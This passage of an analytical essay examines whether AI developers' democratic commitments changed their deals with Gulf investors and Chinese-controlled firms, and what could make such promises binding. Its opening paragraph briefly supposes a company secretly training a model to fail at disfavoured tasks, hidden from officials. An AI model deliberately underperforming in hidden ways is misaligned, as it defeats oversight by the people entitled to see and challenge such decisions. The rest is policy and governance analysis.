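The objection is strongest against a company that overrides its government. Suppose Anthropic had kept Fable 5 open to foreigners in June because it considered the administration illegitimate. It would have claimed the power to decide for 340 million people when their government is no longer legitimate, and no one gave it that power. The United States has courts and elections for challenging officials, and Anthropic used the courts. Secretly training a model to fail at tasks the company disliked would be worse, because officials could not see or challenge the decision. The government told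 Lin it feared something like this, but she found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would do it.

The law lets a company's board decide whom to offer new shares to, so a board that turns down an investor isn't claiming the power to impose sanctions. But if every leading developer refused to serve the same country, together they would impose sanctions that no legislature had passed. Developers that want that result should ask their government to require it.

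But accepting a deal is also a use of unelected power. If a developer sells a capable model to G42, it changes what the UAE's unelected government can do to its people, and neither Emiratis nor Americans voted on that sale. Even if the US government permits the sale, the developer still decides whether to make it and is responsible for that decision either way.

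## Whether the promises have changed what companies did

Several AI developers say that democratic values guide their choice of deals. Sceptics reply that the companies ignore those values when it suits them, such as when a Gulf fund offers money.

### The sceptics' case

Biddle makes this charge against Anthropic. The company's May 2026 paper accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and control ethnic minorities. The paper leaves out Abu Dhabi's rulers, who own part of Anthropic and also censor speech, jail dissidents and watch the public with AI. Freedom House's 2025 ratings gave China the same score as Saudi Arabia, another Gulf state, at nine points out of 100. Biddle adds that the US government already uses AI for intelligence, for war and against minorities, and that the paper does not condemn such uses in themselves.

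Sceptics also think this selectiveness benefits Anthropic commercially. Controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors, and official support for American AI exports helps it find customers. Biddle calls the supposed race with China "a weighty cudgel against regulation", and the legal scholar Matthew Tokson also suspects that the race is used to resist regulation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American companies and officials had promoted the idea of a race to superhuman AI without much evidence that China's government was taking part.

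Abu Dhabi also benefits from the arrangement, because it can present itself as a supporter of safe AI despite jailing its critics. Varghese quotes MGX's statement that Anthropic's May funding would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research".

The sceptics' case is most persuasive as a prediction that a company will talk about democratic principles when they match its interests, and follow its interests when the two conflict. Refusing to deal with China gains an American developer some goodwill in Washington, but refusing Gulf money gains it none, because the US government wants developers to take that money.

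### What the companies reply

Anthropic declined to comment for Biddle's article, in which he concedes that MGX's stake is probably small. The company's published position is that no other authoritarian government is as able as China's to use advanced AI. That is a fair reason to worry most about China, which trains models not far behind the best American ones and has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. But it does little to justify saying nothing about the UAE, because American companies are now supplying the chips and models that the UAE lacked.

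OpenAI's executives defend engagement with undemocratic governments as a way to open closed societies. That defense needs evidence that OpenAI's presence in Abu Dhabi has made someone there freer, and the company has not published any.

Anthropic could also answer that its principles have lost it support in Washington. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in such filings, and this one concerns safety more than democracy. But by then Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War over its limits on Claude's use. It did not sign the department's contract, as it would have if it had wanted only to please officials.

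### A test for whether a value constrains

A stated value constrains a company if the company gives up something of worth that it would otherwise have taken. The first half of this test is fairly easy to check, because a lost sale or investment usually has a price. The second half is harder, since a company may refuse a deal for reasons that have nothing to do with democracy. Four of these reasons come up repeatedly, and each would produce a different pattern of refusals:

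- Law: the company refuses what its government forbids, or will probably forbid soon, and nothing else.
- Security: it refuses deals that endanger its models or buildings, and would be just as wary of an exposed site in a democracy.
- Reputation: it refuses partners the public has heard bad things about, and accepts equally bad ones that few people know.
- Rivalry: it refuses deals that would help a competitor, and accepts money from governments that have no competing model.

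A company acting on a democratic value would treat similar governments alike, including those friendly to the United States.

A promise can constrain a company that keeps it only to avoid embarrassment, because without the promise the company would have less to be embarrassed about. Concern for reputation is therefore only partly a rival explanation for what companies did, and testing whether a promise changed their conduct does not require showing that they were sincere.

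Elon Musk's xAI has not presented itself as a defender of democracies against authoritarian AI, so its deals give a rough idea of what other developers would have done without their stated values.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The costs in the table are estimates, and the explanations are judgements.

| Date | Stated value or promise | Tempting deal | What happened | What the company gave up | Best explanation |
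|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic objects to Saudi money on national security grounds | A Saudi bid for FTX's shares in Anthropic | Anthropic ruled it out, and a firm owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought shares | Almost nothing | Reputation |
| April 2024 | Microsoft promises secure and responsible AI | A $1.5 billion stake in G42 | Microsoft invested, with conditions | Little | American security policy |
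| May 2025 | OpenAI promises to spread democratic AI | A one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI accepted | Nothing | Commercial interest and US approval |
| July 2025 onwards | Amodei rules out large training clusters in the Gulf | Gulf land, power and capital | Anthropic announced data centres in the United States | Perhaps 3.5% of a site's value until the war, then probably nothing | Fear of authoritarian control, then also physical security |
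| September 2025 | Anthropic says AI should advance democratic interests | Sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China | Anthropic refused | Several hundred million dollars of revenue | Security and rivalry, with a narrower value |
| September 2025 to November 2026 | The same | Qatari and Emirati investment | Anthropic accepted | Nothing | Need for capital |
| November 2025 to early 2026 | xAI made no comparable promise | A Saudi data centre and $3 billion from HUMAIN | xAI accepted both | Nothing | Commercial interest |

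### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022. When FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024, Anthropic's founders told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money. The founders did not plan to object to other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2024) reproduced. A Mubadala firm then bought more than half of the $884 million of shares in the first sale.

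This refusal is weaker evidence of principle than it looks, because the proceeds went to FTX's creditors and turning away a Saudi bidder cost Anthropic no money. By contrast, the American talent agency Endeavor returned a $400 million investment to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in 2019, after the murder of Jamal Khashoggi.

National security does not explain the choice of buyer well either. Mubadala was a shareholder in G42, and a congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department that January to investigate G42's links to China. The form of government does not explain the choice well, since Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both hereditary monarchies. Reputation fits best, because Khashoggi's murder had made Saudi money more notorious than Emirati money.

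Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports instead that Anthropic first ruled out the whole region's money on security and moral grounds, then backtracked. If so, the reversal was larger than the 2024 report implies. Either way, Anthropic took Qatar's money eighteen months after the FTX sale, when the sums were much bigger and would go to the company itself. MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets by the time it co-led the February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). This is the sceptics' best example, because Anthropic's earlier objection to a Gulf government's money had cost it nothing, and it accepted Gulf money once refusing would have been expensive.

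Anthropic may have kept to the narrower refusal for longer. In June 2026 Semafor named Saudi-backed HUMAIN as an investor in xAI but not in Anthropic. Since November, though, the Saudi fund has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market.

### The exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving companies under Chinese control. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) estimated the possible effect on revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later wrote that the company had forgone "several hundred million". A loss of $300 million would have been about 6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had just passed $5 billion.

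Sales to China-linked customers were legal when Anthropic gave them up. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) explains that more than a year later, Anthropic's filing still listed American restrictions on serving these customers as a possibility. Anthropic may have been preparing for a ban it expected.

Security and rivalry are harder to rule out, because Anthropic gave both as reasons. It warned that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude in products that served China's military and intelligence services. It also warned that they could use its models to improve their own, a technique called distillation, and then compete with American companies. A business with no interest in democracy would also want to stop competitors from copying its main product.

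The rule's limits help to separate these motives. Anthropic worries about companies that an authoritarian government can compel, and that worry applies to G42 as well, since Emirati law gives it no better protection from its rulers. But Anthropic offers Claude in the UAE, and the records Biddle reviewed suggest G42 and MGX can use it. If Anthropic were acting on a general objection to authoritarian control, it would exclude G42 or at least explain why not. The rule fits the narrower aim of keeping AI away from governments that are hostile to the United States and able to compete with it. Anthropic came close to saying so in its announcement, when it urged AI companies to serve "US and allied strategic interests".

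In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, Amodei cited the lost revenue as proof of the company's patriotism. A sceptic might argue from this that Anthropic gave up the revenue to win goodwill in Washington. If so, it gained little, because the department announced the day after Amodei's statement that it would treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

### Microsoft's conditions on G42

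In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement, worked out with the American and Emirati governments, on security and the responsible use of AI. These terms added to G42's promise to remove its Chinese equipment. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts.

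Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes AI as the Gulf states' hedge against oil's declining influence, which helps explain why G42 accepted these terms. The episode shows that a company can get a state-linked partner to change its conduct by making the change a condition of access to technology. A developer could in principle use the same method to seek protection for dissidents.

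Microsoft's main concern, however, was to keep American technology from reaching China. Officials in Washington shared that concern, and Microsoft needed their permission to ship advanced chips to the UAE. Microsoft gave up little, because G42 also agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, which made it a large customer. The conditions are good evidence that export controls constrain companies, but only weak evidence that democratic values do.

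Microsoft may find it harder to impose similar terms again. G42 can now receive advanced chips without an American licence, so it depends less on a partner that officials trust.

### OpenAI and xAI in the Gulf

OpenAI announced its programme for democratic AI and its Abu Dhabi cluster in the same month, and it has since agreed to bring AI to the emirate's oil company. xAI has made similar deals in the Gulf without describing its work as democratic AI. In November 2025 it announced plans with HUMAIN to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and to use its Grok models across the kingdom. HUMAIN later invested $3 billion in xAI.

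The comparison suggests that OpenAI's promise did not affect whether it dealt with an unelected Gulf government, though it might have affected the terms. OpenAI could have refused an Emirati request to weaken its safeguards or to store users' conversations locally, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it. But nothing in the known record suggests that its democratic commitments led it to give up anything in Abu Dhabi.

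### Whether Anthropic still refuses to train in the Gulf

Anthropic appears to have kept to the limit in Amodei's July 2025 message. By early December 2026 it had announced no training cluster in the Gulf, although it was rapidly signing deals for computing capacity. *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, in The Information, describes agreements with SpaceX, Google and others. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's filing.

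Several of the larger projects have publicly known locations, all in democracies. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with Fluidstack, starting in Texas and New York (Anthropic, 2025). Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a $45 billion agreement for 460 megawatts over six years at the Monarch campus in West Virginia. The computing jobs Anthropic advertised in the Asia-Pacific region were in Australia and Japan, according to The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026).

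The Carnegie model gives the UAE a 3.5% advantage in peacetime. If the Fluidstack sites are worth about what they cost to build, Anthropic gave up roughly $1.75 billion by building them at home. That is more than a year's lost sales to Chinese-controlled companies, but the estimate is rough because the model describes much smaller sites and leaves out any extra capital a Gulf government might have offered.

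Anthropic had other reasons to build in the United States. In its announcement, it emphasised American jobs and said the project would advance the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It chose Fluidstack because the company could deliver power quickly. After Iran began attacking data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, safety was another reason to choose the United States.

These reasons do not explain everything, because other companies facing similar risks kept expanding. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that Amazon planned up to 50 megawatts of capacity in a Saudi "AI Zone" by 2028, and that Microsoft was due to open a Saudi data centre region to customers in November 2026. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to local customers, so OpenAI and xAI are closer comparisons, and both chose the Gulf before the war. From July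 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic therefore probably passed up something that a similar company would have taken. Of the cases in the table, this is the most likely example of a stated value changing a decision.

The commitment is still weak, because Anthropic never published it as a promise. It also leaves room for indirect arrangements. Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud, could serve the model from its own data centres in the Gulf. That would comply with a ban on training clusters there but break Amodei's wider rule against any data centres in the region.

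Keeping to the limit may also become harder. AGSI notes that imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could lengthen waits. If the Gulf becomes safe again while American projects face longer delays, Anthropic will have to decide whether it still objects to building in the Gulf when refusing would mean giving up a lead over its rivals.

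### Devices that could make a promise bind

A company can drop a private rule whenever the rule becomes expensive. It could make the rule harder to drop by giving someone else the power to object, or by publicly promising to follow a set procedure. The methods below differ mainly in who can act when a company breaks its word.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit charter | Shareholders with large enough holdings | Sue the directors |
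| Published criteria for investors | The company's own board | Refuse or return the money |
| Human rights checks under the UN Guiding Principles | No court or regulator directly, though governments can write similar duties into law | Complain to government contact points that apply related OECD guidelines |
| Global Network Initiative | Its board of companies, campaigners, investors and academics | Find that a member has not made a good-faith effort, and expel it |
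| Exclusions by Norway's oil fund | Norway's central bank, on the advice of an ethics council | Sell the fund's shares and publish the reasons |

Anthropic already has a public benefit charter, but the law lets the wrong people enforce it. In Delaware, where the company is registered, shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million of shares. MGX easily meets that threshold, but an Emirati dissident who owns no shares cannot sue. Courts also give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance. The charter is more useful as a defence for directors who turn money down, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that it arguably played a part in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

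The clearest case of a legal mission changing an AI developer's decision involves charity law. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its non-profit parent's control of its business after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both officials are elected and can take a charity to court. No comparable official enforces a benefit corporation's public purpose.

Published criteria for investors would most directly affect whether AI developers take Gulf money, but no leading developer seems to have any. Museums have more experience with such rules. The National Portrait Gallery in London had an ethics committee to consider controversial gifts, and in 2019 the gallery and the Sackler Trust agreed not to go ahead with a £1 million donation. Members of the Sackler family owned the company that made the opioid OxyContin. A developer could publish similar criteria for shareholders,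 such as whether the government behind a fund holds political prisoners. The board could still change the criteria, but staff and journalists would notice.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should look for harm to human rights before and during a business relationship, and act on what they find. Microsoft says it follows them. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft commissioned a review, found evidence that supported parts of the report and cut off some of the unit's services that September. It did so only after journalists had obtained leaked information. Such information would be much harder to get out of an Emirati security agency, so a developer selling to one would need its own way to detect misuse.

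Members of the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others helped to found in 2008, agree to assess the risks to privacy and free expression before they enter a country. Independent assessors review how they do it. Yahoo had learned the need for this in China, where its local business gave the authorities information that helped to convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in 2005. When Yahoo later planned a service for Vietnam, it assessed the human rights risks and decided to run the service from Singapore, where the Vietnamese police could not simply demand users' data. A similar assessment could lead an AI developer to serve Emirati users from a data centre outside the Gulf.

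Norway's state fund screens the companies it invests in. In 2022 the country's central bank excluded Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, from the fund because of an unacceptable risk that it was contributing to serious human rights abuses. Anthropic could adapt this procedure to screen its investors instead. It could ask an outside council to judge each large state-backed investor against published criteria, and publish the council's advice even if it decided not to follow it.

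In November 2025 Norway's parliament paused new ethical exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might become very expensive by forcing the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Parliament had to debate the change and vote on it in public, whereas Anthropic could abandon its limit on Gulf training clusters without telling anyone until construction began.
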